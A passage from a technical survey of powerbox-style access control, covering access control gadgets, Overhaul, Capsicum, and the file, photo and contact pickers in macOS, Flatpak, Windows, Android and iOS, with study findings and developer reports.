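The powerboxes in CapDesk and Polaris needed access to all of the user's files to grant access to any one of them. Roesner and colleagues avoided this by placing gadgets inside other gadgets. A program embeds a "Choose content" button, which belongs to a resource monitor for picking content. When the user clicks it, the monitor opens a window that displays gadgets from the programs that store content. Each gadget lists its own program's items, so the monitor doesn't need to read the user's files. If the user selects a photo in Dropbox's gadget, the kernel fetches the photo from Dropbox and delivers it to the program that embedded the button, without passing it through the monitor.

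With this arrangement, a flaw in the picker no longer exposes everything the user owns. Dropbox can still read what the user keeps in Dropbox, as it could before. Each provider can also present its content in a suitable form, which helps with content that doesn't look much like files, such as lists of friends.

Searching is more awkward because the picker sends the user's search terms to every provider, so all of them learn what the user is looking for. Each provider also scores the relevance of its own results and could exaggerate the scores to get more attention. Roesner and colleagues built the access control for searching but left ranking to others.

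The team added the whole design to ServiceOS, an experimental operating system, with about 2,500 lines of code. The resource monitor for the camera took about 30 lines and the one for picking content about 285. Microsoft Word could use the gadgets with an add-in of about 145 lines. During a drag and drop, a mouse event took 0.47 milliseconds on average to reach a program, close to the 0.45 in Windows.

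### Evidence from browser flaws and Android programs

To see how much harm the design might prevent, Roesner and colleagues collected 631 publicly known vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Most were memory errors and other flaws that let a website escape its isolation, and gadgets do not address these. Only 70 concerned access to resources that belong to the user, 44 in Chrome and 26 in Firefox. The team judged that their design would rule out 36 of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 25 of the Firefox ones.

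These included all 5 clickjacking flaws, all 7 that let a website fake the user's actions, and 37 of the 39 that leaked the user's data. The design would have stopped only 1 of the 8 flaws involving harmful content that a user copies from one program into another. The team reported these results as 82 percent for Chrome and 96 percent for Firefox, which is correct for the 70 flaws, but the design would have removed about one in ten of all 631. The designers judged this themselves from bug reports and did not run the attacks.

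The team then examined 100 Android programs, the 50 most popular paid and the 50 most popular free ones as of November 3, 2011. They went through each program's menus to find out what it did with the resources it had requested, and counted 143 uses. Android gave permanent access for all of them, but 89 uses, or 62 percent, directly followed something the user did and needed only one-time or session access. Another 11 could have followed a schedule, and 12 needed permanent access. Eleven more had nothing to do with the program's main purpose and served things like advertising. The team could not determine the purpose of the remaining 20.

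Nine programs needed some access that did not directly follow a user action. Scheduling gadgets would have been enough for three. A fourth only displayed information from another program and could have embedded that program instead. That left five programs out of 100 that needed permanent access, for instance to respond to incoming text messages. The number could be higher, because some of the 20 unexplained uses may have served background functions that the team did not find.

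The survey team also compared 55 buttons and similar elements. Of these, 40 differed from a common form only in color or size, so a slightly adjustable gadget could replace them. Developers would have to redesign the other 15 or submit them for review. Only 5 of the surveyed programs used two resources at once, in three combinations, so a fixed set of combined gadgets would cover them.

### What users expected

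The 139 people who took the cursor test also answered questions about the clipboard. The most common belief, held by more than 40 percent, was that a program could read the clipboard only when the user pasted, although programs could read it at any time. Roesner and colleagues wrote that most users believed the clipboard already had the protection the paper proposed, but 40 percent is well short of a majority.

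They surveyed another 186 people about location, the camera and text messages. The participants looked at screenshots of real Android programs and said when they thought each program could use a resource and when it should be able to. Averaged over the three resources, most people thought a program could not use a resource before the user pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it should not be able to. But most participants knew that programs could obtain their location without a button press, and they minded this less than unexpected use of the camera or text messages.

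Permanent access confused people more. One program in the survey sent a text message whenever the user missed a call. Sixty-two percent of respondents thought the system allowed the program to send messages only after a missed call, but Android let it send them at any time. Seventy-four percent thought the system should have such a limit. Another program displayed reminders at places the user had chosen. Sixty-nine percent recognized that it needed permanent access to location, but only 59 percent thought it should have that access.

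These answers support the design, since many people already assumed that programs worked roughly the way gadgets would make them work. But the people surveyed were not typical. Of the 186, 154 were men, and 92 percent had used a smartphone when many people had not. More importantly, participants in both studies answered questions about existing programs or tried the EROS-style cursor. No one used the new gadgets, so the studies didn't measure how often people would press one by mistake.

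### Real clicks that users did not mean

Roesner and colleagues assumed that the kernel was secure and that an attacker controlled an ordinary program. They left out cases where a user mistakes a malicious program for a good one. Someone who presses the camera button in a fake Facebook program gives it a photo, even though every part of the trusted path works as intended. They also left out what happens to data after a grant, which was the most serious gap in Polaris too. The design also doesn't ensure that a program sharing content with another provides the item the user asked for.

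A malicious program might also mislead users about what a genuine gadget does. Roesner and colleagues gave the example of a tic-tac-toe game that uses location gadgets as its circles. The gadget is fully visible and the click is real, but the player only means to make a move. A program could also display "Push Ctrl-V to win the game!" and collect whatever is on the clipboard. The team admitted that such tricks may be easier with gadgets than with prompts, because a prompt at least interrupts the game.

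They preferred gadgets anyway because people learn to click through prompts, and programs can trick people into accepting those too. They added that a trick like this shows clear malicious intent, which exposes the vendor to legal action. That should deter an established company but not an anonymous criminal. The tic-tac-toe game works because a trusted path can establish that the user clicked a certain button, but not that the user understood what the button would do.

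### Overhaul: using the time of the last click

Gadgets require changes to the operating system and to every program that uses them. Other researchers tried to infer what users wanted from how they used existing programs. Shirley and Evans (2008), in *The User is Not the Enemy*, recorded the history of user and program actions and wrote access rules based on the user's likely intentions. In their experiments, a very simple policy prevented a significant amount of damage from malware and did not interfere with most harmless programs.

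*Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) relies mainly on the time of the user's last input. The researchers had noticed that ordinary programs usually turn on the camera or microphone immediately after the user clicks or types. In their modified version of Linux and X11, the display server checks that each input comes from real hardware and reports its time and the receiving program to the kernel. When a program requests the camera, the kernel grants access only if the user last clicked or typed in that program less than two seconds earlier. The team chose two seconds because limits below one second could block legitimate programs.

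Overhaul then displays an alert at the top of the screen naming the program and the device. So that programs cannot imitate the alert, it includes a picture the user chose in advance, such as a cat. Similar timing rules apply to the clipboard and screenshots, although clipboard access produces no alert. To prevent clickjacking, Overhaul ignores input to a window that has not been visible long enough.

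One process may receive a click while another opens the camera, as when a browser receives the click in its main window but runs a video call in a separate process. When a process starts another process or sends it a message, Overhaul therefore copies the time of the first process's last input to the second. Browsers would stop working without this copying, but it also lets one click open the camera to several programs.

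The team tested Overhaul with 46 computer science students. All of them found making a Skype call no different from usual. Then, while they searched the web, a hidden program tried to use the camera, and Overhaul blocked it and displayed an alert. Twenty-four students stopped and reported the alert at once, another 16 mentioned it when asked, and six noticed nothing. The team also tried 58 programs that use the camera, microphone or screen, and 50 that use the clipboard. The only unnecessary alert appeared when Skype tried to open the camera as the computer started. Delayed screenshots did not work because the two-second limit ran out first. In tests that repeated single operations up to billions of times, Overhaul slowed the computer by less than 3 percent.

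For 21 days, one author also ran spyware on two of their own computers. It collected passwords, emails and bank details from the unprotected computer, but nothing from the one with Overhaul. However, the spyware ran in the background and never received a click, so it was the easiest kind of program for Overhaul to stop.

A malicious game would be much harder to stop. Each time the player clicks, the game has two seconds to open the microphone. Overhaul checks only when a program opens the device, so the game could then keep recording. The player would have to notice the alert, and by then the recording would have started. Onarlioglu and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantees were strictly weaker than those of gadgets, because Overhaul cannot match a click to a particular purpose. They accepted this so that existing programs would work without changes.

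The 2017 version of *Aware*, another system for controlling cameras and microphones, raised a further objection to timing: a malicious program may be able to use a click that the user meant for a different program. It also criticized gadgets because users cannot verify which operation a program has requested. The 2016 version combined system defenses with changes to what the user sees on mobile devices. In tests, it blocked every attack that lacked the user's consent and helped users recognize 82 percent of the attacks that tried to trick them, while slowing the system by at most 4.79 percent. Gadgets had not solved the problem of such tricks, so 82 percent is real progress, although nearly one in five still worked.

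### AUDACIOUS: gadgets without a new operating system

In *AUDACIOUS* (2016), Ringer, Grossman and Roesner kept the gadgets but tried to avoid changing the operating system. They worked with Android apps, where this is difficult because borrowed code normally runs as part of the app that uses it. An unmodified kernel doesn't stop the app from altering a borrowed gadget or pressing it through software. It also doesn't stop an app that already has Android's permission to use the camera from ignoring the gadget altogether.

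AUDACIOUS therefore depends on checking the apps. It combines static analysis, which examines an app's code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which observes the app as it runs. A mistake in the analysis could let an app bypass the gadgets. AUDACIOUS also cannot protect users from an unchecked app, whereas the ServiceOS kernel could confine one. Developers have to add gadgets to their apps, which Overhaul did not require. In return, a click on a gadget has a definite meaning, and people can keep their existing operating system.

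## Desktop sandboxes with system file pickers, 2010 to 2026

While researchers designed gadgets for cameras and clipboards, the makers of desktop systems adopted the simplest kind of powerbox, a file picker drawn by the system. A picker limits a program only if the program cannot open files without it, so each desktop also needed a sandbox, which blocks a program's access to most of the computer. macOS, Windows and many Linux desktops now have both. These systems differ mainly in what the program receives after the user picks a file and in how long the program can keep it.

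### Capsicum: turning open files into capabilities

A Unix file descriptor is close to a capability, but it doesn't restrict a program enough. A program that has opened a file only for reading can still use the descriptor to change the file's permissions, and it can also open other files by name. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added the missing restrictions to FreeBSD, a free version of Unix.

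Capsicum adds two system calls. `cap_new` wraps a descriptor in a capability that allows only certain operations, chosen from about 60 rights. The kernel lets a program wrap the capability again to remove more rights, but not to add any. `cap_enter` puts a program into capability mode, where it cannot use file paths or other system-wide names. Neither the program nor any program it starts can leave this mode.

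A capability can also refer to a directory, which lets a program open the files below it. Capsicum rejects any path that contains "..", the Unix name for the directory above, because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise rearrange the directories during a lookup and reach files outside the directory they were given.

The team tried this on existing programs. `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic, opens almost everything it needs when it starts, so two added lines were enough to put it into capability mode. The team then found that `tcpdump` could still read the user's keystrokes from the terminal, and that it could no longer look up computer names because a library opened a configuration file too late. Fixing such problems brought the change to about ten lines. The compression program `gzip` took 409 lines. Its main process opens the input and output files and passes only those two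 descriptors to a sandbox, which adds about 2.4 milliseconds to each run. The Chromium browser, which its developers had already divided into separate processes, took about 100 lines, compared with more than 22,000 for its Windows sandbox.

These programs either use only files that can be identified at startup or have a trusted part that can open more later. Capsicum has no picker, so a word processor in capability mode would need some other component to pass it files while it runs.

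### Opening a file on a Mac

macOS has such a component. Apple has required programs in its Mac App Store to run in its App Sandbox since June 1, 2012, as Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues (2019), in *State of the Sandbox*, note, and Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* still lists this requirement. Programs from elsewhere can do without it. According to Make Tech Easier's *How macOS App Sandboxing Protects Users*, the mechanism behind the file dialogs even has the name Powerbox.

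A sandboxed program can use its own private folder, called a container, and read system files, but it starts with no access to the user's documents. Mothers Ruin's *URL Bookmarks and Security-scoping* explains, based on reverse engineering, what happens when the user opens a document.

1. The program requests the standard Open dialog.
2. A separate service, which is not sandboxed and can read all of the user's files, displays the dialog.
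3. The user picks a file, such as `todo.txt` on the desktop.
4. The service obtains a token from the kernel that allows its holder to open that path, and sends it to the program.
5. The program presents the token to the kernel, which checks it and extends the program's sandbox to include the file.

The token is a line of text containing the file's path, the permitted operation and some details about the file. To prevent programs from forging tokens for other paths, the kernel adds an authentication code, a kind of checksum that requires a secret key to compute. The kernel chooses the key at random each time the Mac starts and never reveals it. If a program changes the path, the code no longer matches and the kernel rejects the token, so the token can serve as a capability even though it is only text.

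Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* adds that dragging a file onto the program's icon in the Dock has the same effect. The developer decides in advance whether the program gets read-only or read-write access to the files its users select. A program can give up access when it has finished with a file. If the user picks a folder, the program gets access to everything inside it, including nested folders, which can be far more than the user intended.

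### Keeping access after a restart

After a restart, the kernel has a new key and rejects all the old tokens. That would make a list of recent documents useless, so macOS lets a program save a security-scoped bookmark. A service called ScopedBookmarkAgent checks that the program currently has access to the file and then creates a record of it. The record includes the file's identifying number on the disk as well as its path, which helps macOS find the file again if the user renames or moves it. The agent protects the record with another authentication code, which it computes in two steps:

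`program key = HMAC(user's secret, program's identifier)`

`code = HMAC(program key, bookmark data)`

HMAC is the standard method for computing such codes, and the user's secret is a random number kept by the agent. The program stores the bookmark among its own files. When the program presents the bookmark months later, the agent checks the code and issues a new token without involving the user.

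The token is more like a capability than a bookmark is, because any process that holds the token can use it. A bookmark works only for one program run by one user, so another program cannot use a stolen one. To share a file with a helper process, a program instead sends an ordinary bookmark, which carries a fresh token. The program can also make a stored bookmark read-only, even if it can currently write to the file.

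Bookmarks also add to what the user has to trust. Access for one session depends on the kernel and the dialog service, while lasting access also depends on the agent, its secret and the place where macOS keeps that secret. Microsoft's *Analyzing CVE-2025-31191* (2025) disclosed a flaw in how macOS protected the secret. Without any action by the user, a sandboxed program that used bookmarks could make the agent accept grants the user had never made, and then escape the sandbox. An attack through Microsoft Office would have been complex and required macros to be turned on. Apple released a fix on March 31, 2025, and, according to Mothers Ruin, moved the secret to a store that only the agent can open. The picker was not at fault, and a system that forgot every selection at restart would have avoided the flaw but been less convenient.

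A bug can also make a program lose its stored access to files the user has already chosen. In *Creating file bookmarks doesn't work anymore on macOS 15 Sequoia*, a developer reported that macOS could no longer retrieve the key it needed and that existing bookmarks had suddenly stopped working. *Security-scoped bookmarks for URL access* mentions a major bug in macOS 15 that Apple fixed in version 15.1.

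### Flatpak's file system of chosen files

Flatpak distributes Linux programs in sandboxes. According to Flatpak's own history, a public operating system first used it by default in August 2016, and the KDE desktop gained initial support for its pickers in May 2017. Flathub, the main store for these programs, had more than 435 million downloads in 2025 (Borisov, *Flathub Sees Over 435 Million Downloads in 2025*).

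A Flatpak program reaches outside its sandbox through portals, services that run outside the sandbox and usually involve the user. Opening a file involves two portals, one that displays the picker (Flatpak's *File Chooser*) and one that delivers the file (Flatpak's *Document portal*).

1. The program calls the file chooser portal. It can suggest a starting folder and request several files, or a folder instead of a file.
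2. The desktop displays the picker outside the sandbox.
3. The user picks a file, such as `letter.odt`.
4. The system registers the file with the document portal. To register a file, a component must supply an open descriptor for it, which proves that the component has access itself.
5. The file appears to the program in a special folder, for example as `/run/user/1000/doc/b9b41fb7/letter.odt`, and the program opens it there.

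The folder belongs to a file system run by an ordinary program instead of the kernel's disk software. Each sandboxed program sees only the files it is allowed to use. Unlike Polaris, Flatpak gives the program the original file instead of a copy.

The right to open the file depends on the document portal's list of programs and their permissions, so the path is not a capability and the design is closer to an access control list. The advantage of using a path is that old code expecting one can usually work with it. The list also makes access simple to revoke. The portal has one call that lists the files available to a program and another that revokes permissions. Sandboxed programs cannot call up the list, so they can't use it to see what the user has opened elsewhere.

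The four permissions are to read, write, delete and give other programs access. An entry can last for the session or permanently. By default, the picker reports a chosen file as not writable. In a KDE code review, developers noted that people could therefore open a document but not save their changes. They discussed making every chosen file writable or adding an option to the dialog, but one objected that an option would burden users with a technical detail. The choice is difficult because clicking "Open" identifies a file but not what the program may do with it. Someone opening a letter in an editor probably means to change it, while someone choosing a photo to upload does not.

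Users may also misunderstand the dialog. *Sandboxing stopped* (2026) is a question from a Flathub user who thought every installed program could see all of their folders. The reply said the user had probably seen the system's picker, which displays all folders but gives the program only the chosen file. Because a powerbox looks like the program's own window, people may not realize it is protecting them.

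### Windows apps and a comparison

Windows has a similar picker for apps built on the Universal Windows Platform, Microsoft's framework for sandboxed apps. Microsoft's *File access permissions* explains that an app can use a picked file or folder until the app closes. Dragging an item into the app or opening it with the app grants the same access. To keep access for longer, the app adds the item to its future-access list and receives a token, a short piece of text it can later use to retrieve the item.

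The future-access list can hold 1,000 items, and each can be a whole folder. According to Microsoft's *Track recently used files and folders*, Windows never removes items from this list. When it is full, the app has to remove something before it can add more. An app that never clears the list keeps access to files the user may have picked once, years ago. A separate list of recently used items holds only 25, and Windows drops the oldest automatically.

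| | macOS App Sandbox | Flatpak | Windows app picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | A signed token for one path | A path in a special file system, plus an entry in a permissions list | A file or folder object, plus a token if the app stores it |
| Read or write | The developer chooses the maximum, and a stored bookmark can be read-only | Separate permissions, with files not writable by default | Microsoft's guide describes no separate choice for picked items |
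| Duration | Until the program ends, or longer with a bookmark | One session or permanent | Until the app closes, or longer through the future-access list |
| How the user sees and revokes grants | The program can release a file, but Apple's guide describes no list for users | A terminal command shows the stored permissions, and the portal can revoke them | The app manages its own list, and the setting for users covers only broad access |

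Flatpak shows users most clearly what programs can still open, though probably only users comfortable with a terminal will find this information. On the other two systems, users mostly depend on developers to give up access that a program no longer needs. This weakens a design meant to protect people from programs they don't trust, because the developer of a hostile program has no reason to give up access.

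### When one file is not enough

Polaris left the problem of linked files unsolved, and Apple has several ways to handle it. A program can declare types of related files, such as a version of a document in another format. When the user opens the document, macOS lets the program open the related file too. For larger projects, a document can contain bookmarks to its images or source code, and any program that can open the document can use those bookmarks.

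A program can create such a bookmark only for a file it can already open, so a link in a document is not enough to gain access. But Mothers Ruin explains that the key for these bookmarks travels with the document. If the key survives the transfer and the recipient's Mac can find the linked file, the recipient's program gets access to it, even though someone else may have chosen the file. Mothers Ruin was unsure whether anyone uses these bookmarks.

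An Apple support engineer suggested a simpler method in *Accessing linked files when sandboxed*. The program finds the deepest folder that contains all the linked files, has the user pick it and saves bookmarks to the individual files. This works well if the files are close together, but if one image is in Documents and another is in Downloads, the user has to pick their home folder. *Modern AppKit File Permissions* notes that some items in the chosen folder may be stored elsewhere, so the program may have to prompt the user again and store several bookmarks for what looks like one folder.

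A program that converts a video and saves the result next to the original has a similar problem, because the user picked only the original. It can show a save dialog with the folder and name already filled in, which adds one click per file. For a hundred files, having the user pick an output folder is more practical.

Lists of recent files fail for a different reason on Linux. Snapcraft's *XDG desktop portals*, part of the documentation for Snap, another Linux sandbox, warns that the path a program sees differs from the one the user chose. In Launchpad's *XDG Desktop Portal should show "nice" user path*, a browser user had to select the same download folder for every download, apparently because the browser had remembered the portal's path instead of the folder's. In *Persisting recent file access across reboots in a Flatpak sandbox*, a developer trying to restore recent files learned that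 Flatpak keeps the permissions after a restart, and then suspected that the problem came from the program saving the portal's path.

The document portal now has a call that returns a file's real path. However, an answer in *How to have persistent Unix File Descriptors between sandbox and host?* noted that older systems lack the call, and that the easiest solution was still to give the program broader access to the file system. A developer who only needs to display one file's name correctly can therefore end up requesting access to thousands of files.

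Command-line tools have trouble because they receive filenames instead of selections. In *Access to user files from within a Flatpak*, a developer's program let the user pick a file and then passed its path to `exiftool`, which reads information stored in photos. Once the program was installed as a Flatpak, `exiftool` reported that the file did not exist. The developer suspected that the sandbox was the cause. Plash had dealt with typed filenames by having the shell grant access to each one. Windows uses a much coarser rule for sandboxed apps that can be started from a command line, giving them access to the folder where the user starts them and everything below it. Someone who starts one in their home folder gives it access to nearly all their files.

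Some programs need broad access even when the system has a file picker. A backup program has to read the whole disk, and macOS lets users allow this in System Settings. A Mac program can also request access to standard folders such as Music. Windows has a permission for all of the user's files, which was on by default in the April 2018 update and off by default from October 2018. Flatpak lets a program's packagers request access to the home folder or nearly the whole file system in advance.

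A reader's comment under LWN's *Distributors entering Flatpakland* (2022) explains why it would work badly for Flatpak to display a prompt whenever a program opens a file by name. Programs are written to get an answer almost at once, and many would freeze while they waited for the user, who couldn't even move or close their windows. A program that calls a picker is already written to wait.

### How many programs have broad access

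The best figures for Linux come from *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (2022), in which Dunlap, Enck and Reaves compared 283 programs available as both Flatpaks and Snaps in September 2020. Of the Flatpaks, 27.6 percent could access the host's file system and another 14.1 percent could access the user's home folder. They counted all of these programs, 41.7 percent in total, as able to escape the sandbox, because a program that can write to the home folder can alter files that run other commands. Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions* recommends that, wherever possible, programs use portals instead of blanket access and keep any access read-only. Only four of the 283 programs requested read-only access to the host or home folder.

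Another 34 percent of the Flatpaks had access to particular folders, such as Documents. That leaves about 23 percent with no advance permission to open the user's files. Only for these could the picker fully control access to those files, and some of them, such as games, may never open a user's file. Snap was stricter in one respect, because its permission for the home folder leaves out hidden files, where many programs keep their settings. But 9.9 percent of the Snaps ran with no sandbox.

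The trend over the following ten months was encouraging. Thirty Flatpaks added file permissions, and 27 of these additions were for particular folders. The permission packagers removed most often was access to the home folder. The messaging program Signal, for instance, replaced it with access to specific folders.

On the Mac, broad permissions are less common among sandboxed programs. *R+R*, by Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova, repeated the 2019 study by Blochberger and colleagues about five years later, added open-source programs, and reports the share of sandboxed programs that had each permission.

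| Permission | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write files the user selects | 45.4% | 53.9% |
| Only read files the user selects | 7.6% | 16.6% |
| Store access in bookmarks | 10.6% | 15.5% |
| Read and write the Downloads folder | 5.5% | 6.4% |

No other standard folder reached 5 percent. So at least half of the sandboxed programs could use the picker, and few could open even one of these folders without it. Part of the difference from Linux is that a Mac program cannot get access to the whole disk by declaring a permission, because the user has to allow it in System Settings.

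Many Mac programs avoid the sandbox altogether. In 2024, 99.1 percent of the App Store programs the team analyzed were sandboxed, but only 26 percent of those from MacUpdate, an independent download site, and 18 percent of the open-source ones were. MacUpdate's share had been 11 percent in 2019, but the rise may be smaller than it looks, because the later MacUpdate sample had only 564 programs and the team could not launch many of the others it had downloaded. Of 50 programs available both in the App Store and from open-source collections, 23 used the sandbox only in the App Store version. Their developers could evidently make the programs work with a sandbox but left it out when Apple did not require it.

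On Linux, the person who packages a program is often not its developer and cannot rewrite it to use the picker. The packager must then either grant the program broad access or let parts of it fail. Dunlap and colleagues found such a failure in NordPass, a password manager. Its Flatpak had no file permissions and did not use the portal, so when users tried to import a list of passwords, the dialog showed only files inside the sandbox. The team tested 32 programs whose Flatpak and Snap versions had different file permissions. Ten of the Flatpaks lacked access they needed, and only two had access they didn't need.

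They suspected that many programs could give up their file permissions if they used the file chooser portal. Seaborn had shown in 2005 that changing a shared toolkit could spare developers the work of switching each program. But by 2022, developers had spent five years discussing a suitable file picker for Electron, the framework behind Slack and many other desktop programs. Linux App Summit's *Flatpak and Portals* (2026), a status report by people who work on the project, called Flatpak itself "stagnant". Maintenance and security work continued, but proposed features waited for months or years.

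## Phones: from intents to photo and contact pickers, 2008 to 2026

Phone makers could build in sandboxes from the start, while desktop makers had to fit them around programs that expected to open any file. Android, which went on sale in 2008, gives each app its own Unix user account, much as Polaris did for programs on Windows XP, so one app can't read another's private files. Apps still need each other's data, for instance when someone adds a photo to a message. Android has long let an app get that data either through a permission covering everything of one kind, such as all contacts, or by having the user pick a single item to share with it. Many developers chose the permission, and in the 2020s Apple and Google began to push them toward narrower access.

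### Intents and content addresses

OWASP's *MASTG-KNOW-0137*, a reference page for app security testers, defines an intent as a message that requests an action from another app component. Android delivers an explicit intent to the component it names. An implicit intent names only an action, such as picking a contact, and Android searches the installed apps for a component that can perform it.

The reply to a pick request is a content address. Google's *Content provider basics* gives the example `content://user_dictionary/words/4`, which refers to the word in row 4 of the phone's user dictionary. The first part of the address identifies a content provider, the part of an app that manages access to its data. Any app can write such an address, so the address alone gives no access. A provider usually requires a permission as well.

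Android's early developer guide, which Linuxtopia reproduces, describes an exception for single items. Suppose someone taps an image attached to an email. The image viewer has no permission to read mail and doesn't need it. The mail app starts the viewer with an intent that contains the attachment's address and a flag granting read access to it. The viewer can then open that attachment but no other mail. The guide calls this a "capability-style model".

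Picking an item uses the same kind of grant in the other direction.

1. An app sends an implicit intent to pick, for example, a photo.
2. Android starts another app that can handle the request, and that app displays its photos in its own window.
3. The user picks one.
4. The second app returns the photo's content address with a flag that grants temporary read access.
5. Android records the grant, and the first app can open the photo.

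This is a powerbox, although the picker may belong to the app that holds the data rather than to Android. That app can already read everything it displays, so showing the picker gives it no new access, but it could return a photo the user didn't choose. The handle consists of the content address and Android's record of which apps may use it. As with Flatpak's document portal, another app that learns the address can't open the photo with it.

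An intent is not a powerbox if the sender has chosen the item to share. In the email example, the user taps an attachment, but the mail app chooses which item's address to put in the intent and what access to grant. The viewer gets access to only one item, which fits the principle of least authority, but nothing shows Android that the user selected it. An explicit intent also fixes the recipient, so the user may not choose anything.

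These grants can end sooner than developers expect. CommonsWare's *Uri Access Lifetime* (2020) explains that a screen that passes an address it received to another screen must pass on the permission too. To open the item the next day, an app needs a longer grant or its own copy. By 2025, when CommonsWare published *Once Again, Uri Access Lifetime Is Shorter Than You Might Think*, the problem had become less common because many apps ran all their screens inside one component.

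### The Storage Access Framework

Android 4.4 added a common picker for documents, the Storage Access Framework. It shows files on the phone and from cloud services that supply a document provider. As Google's *Access documents and other files from shared storage* explains, an app can request an existing file, a place to save a new one, or, since Android 5.0, a whole folder. It needs no permission for these because the user selects what it may use. The app can suggest a starting folder and limit which file types appear.

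The app gets read and write access to the chosen item, and can delete it if the provider supports deletion. Flatpak's picker, by contrast, reports a chosen file as not writable by default.

A grant normally lasts until the phone restarts. Google gives the example of an image editor that lists the last five pictures its user edited. To reopen them after a restart without sending the user back to the picker, the editor must "take" the persistable grant that Android offers with the selection. According to CommonsWare's *Scoped Storage Stories* (2019), an app can also list the grants it has taken and release those it no longer needs. As on macOS and Windows, the app's developer, rather than the user, decides whether access to a picked file should last.

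As on the Mac, a grant for a folder covers everything inside it. But since Android 11, the picker has not let users give an app the top level of the phone's storage, the Download folder, or some folders that hold other apps' files. CommonsWare's *Android 11+ Restrictions* objects that Google had promoted the framework as the way for apps to reach whatever content the user wanted to work with, and that Android now blocks selections Google doesn't like. The criticism is fair, since a user may have good reasons to pick the Download folder. But a user could pick the top level without realizing how much it contains, and a hostile app could encourage that mistake.

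### What broad permissions gave away

Before Android had finer controls for photos, one storage permission covered all of them, so users could not grant access to a single picture. The permission's name referred to "external storage", which gave most people little idea that it concerned their photos. *PhotoSafer* (2018), a proposal for protecting private photos, examined the top 200 free apps on Apkpure, an independent Android app store, and found that 82 percent had complete access to stored photos.

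Apple's system had the same weakness. *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021) found that photo library access was the most common permission on iOS, present in about 60 percent of apps. Once an app has a permission like this, it can usually read the data at any time without the user's knowledge. With a picker, the app gets only the items the user selects, so it doesn't gain access to new photos as the user takes them.

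The 82 percent describes what the apps' permissions allowed, and neither figure measures how many photos the apps read. Some apps, such as photo galleries, needed the whole collection, but a messaging app that sends three pictures a week could get the same access.

### Photo pickers

Android's photo picker shows the user's library with the newest items first. The app receives addresses for the selected photos and videos and can't open the rest. According to Google's *Photo picker*, access lasts until the phone restarts or the app stops, but an app can extend it, for example to finish uploading a large video. Google also provides the picker through Play services for phones running versions as old as Android 4.4. If a phone doesn't have it, the standard library opens the document picker instead, so developers don't need to write separate code for those phones.

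Some apps got the picker without any change to their code. According to Esper, Google made the photo picker respond to an older type of intent for getting content, which had previously opened the system's file picker. Seaborn's patch for Linux had likewise not required changes to applications' code.

A separate window interrupts someone who is writing a message, so Google also made a picker that an app can place inside its own screen. A comment in the Android Open Source Project's source code confirms that the picker's own process draws it, not the app. With Google's *Embedded photo picker*, each tap on a photo grants access immediately, and a second tap revokes it. The app can limit the picker's size and set an accent color, but the color has to be opaque and neither too dark nor too bright. Revocation stops the app from opening the photo again, but it can't recover a copy that the app has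 already sent somewhere.

Some developers objected on the Google Issue Tracker that the photo picker withholds the location stored in a photo, even though Android has a separate permission that lets users share it. One developer said this affected apps for mapping vacation photos and recording where people found mushrooms, as well as many professional apps. Removing the location is a form of attenuation, and it protects people who don't know that a picture can reveal where they live. But if a user wants to share the location and the picker offers no way to do so, the developer has a reason to request access to the entire library instead.

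Apple added a document picker in iOS 8, in 2014. It displays files on the device and in cloud services, and gives the app access to the user's selection, as the Mac's Open dialog does. Apple added a photo picker in iOS 14, in 2020, which appears inside the requesting app but runs in a separate process. The app can't read or screenshot the pictures in the picker. The app receives only the ones the user selects and doesn't need permission for the photo library.

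### Partial access to photos and contacts

iOS 14 also changed the permission prompt for the photo library. Besides allowing or refusing full access, users could now choose particular photos for the app to see. Android 14 added a similar option. Google recommends that developers who have built their own photo galleries adapt them, because Android otherwise runs the app in a compatibility mode.

Partial access resembles a picker in that the user selects each item. However, the app asks for the photo library, perhaps before the user has any particular photo in mind, and then keeps access to the chosen set. To send another photo later, the user must first add it to that set, while with an ordinary photo picker, selecting the photo is enough. An advantage of partial access is that existing apps can keep using the normal library interface, which gives them fewer photos.

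Apple extended this option to contacts in iOS 18, in 2024. An app's request now leads to two questions. The first, according to Apple's *Contact Access Button 소개*, is whether to share contacts at all. If the user agrees, the second is whether to share all contacts or only selected ones. Developers did not have to do any work for the new screens to appear, according to *iOS 18 cracks down on apps asking for full address book access* (2024). Apple's *Accessing the contact store* notes that an app with full access under an earlier version keeps it.

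An app with limited access to contacts can display a system button, Apple's *ContactAccessButton*, that lets the user authorize more of them. When the user searches for a friend within the app, the button offers a matching contact that the app can't yet see. Tapping the button both identifies the friend and grants access. Apple requires the button to be legible and unobstructed, following the same reasoning as the research on access control gadgets.

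Social apps had the most to lose from limited contact access, since many of them upload a new user's address book to find friends who already have accounts. Digital Trends noted that they also use it to recommend people. Nikita Bier, who had built and sold two fast-growing social apps, joked that the change was "the end of the world". Other developers could adapt easily. *iOS SDK Limited Contact Permission* explains that First Orion, which supplies software for other companies' apps, changed its code to treat limited access as a valid permission because an app with limited access can still create contacts.

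Limiting access by time is harder. iOS 27, released in 2026, can restrict how far back an app may read a person's health data. In *iOS 27 Health permissions*, a developer discussion from that August, one participant argued that the privacy gain looked small because the app keeps all future data indefinitely. An app that starts with 30 days of records will have a year of them if the user keeps it that long. Another developer complained that about one in five times they unlocked their phone, it prompted them to review a permission they had already granted. That is one person's experience with a new system, but it shows how limiting access can bring back the prompts that pickers avoid.

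The available figures mostly describe how often people see permission requests, not how well they understand partial access. In a survey for *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 81.6 percent of users recalled requests for photos and 54.7 percent recalled requests for contacts in apps they had used often during the past year. The figure for location was 98.1 percent, possibly because people are sensitive about it and remember it better. Developers interviewed for the study understood most permissions but confused some of them, such as those for location while an app is open and while it runs in the background. Users may well have similar trouble telling access to chosen photos from access to the whole library, but the survey did not test this.

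### Android's new contact picker

Android could already let users pick a contact in 2008, but the result was often useless without a broader permission. *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor* (robingenz, 2026), a guide for app developers, explains that Android keeps a contact's identifier in one table and the phone numbers and email addresses in another. Before Android 17, picking a person granted access only to an entry in the first table, so the app could identify the contact and display the name but couldn't read the number. An app could avoid the problem by having the user pick a phone number instead of a person, but many developers requested permission for the entire address book.

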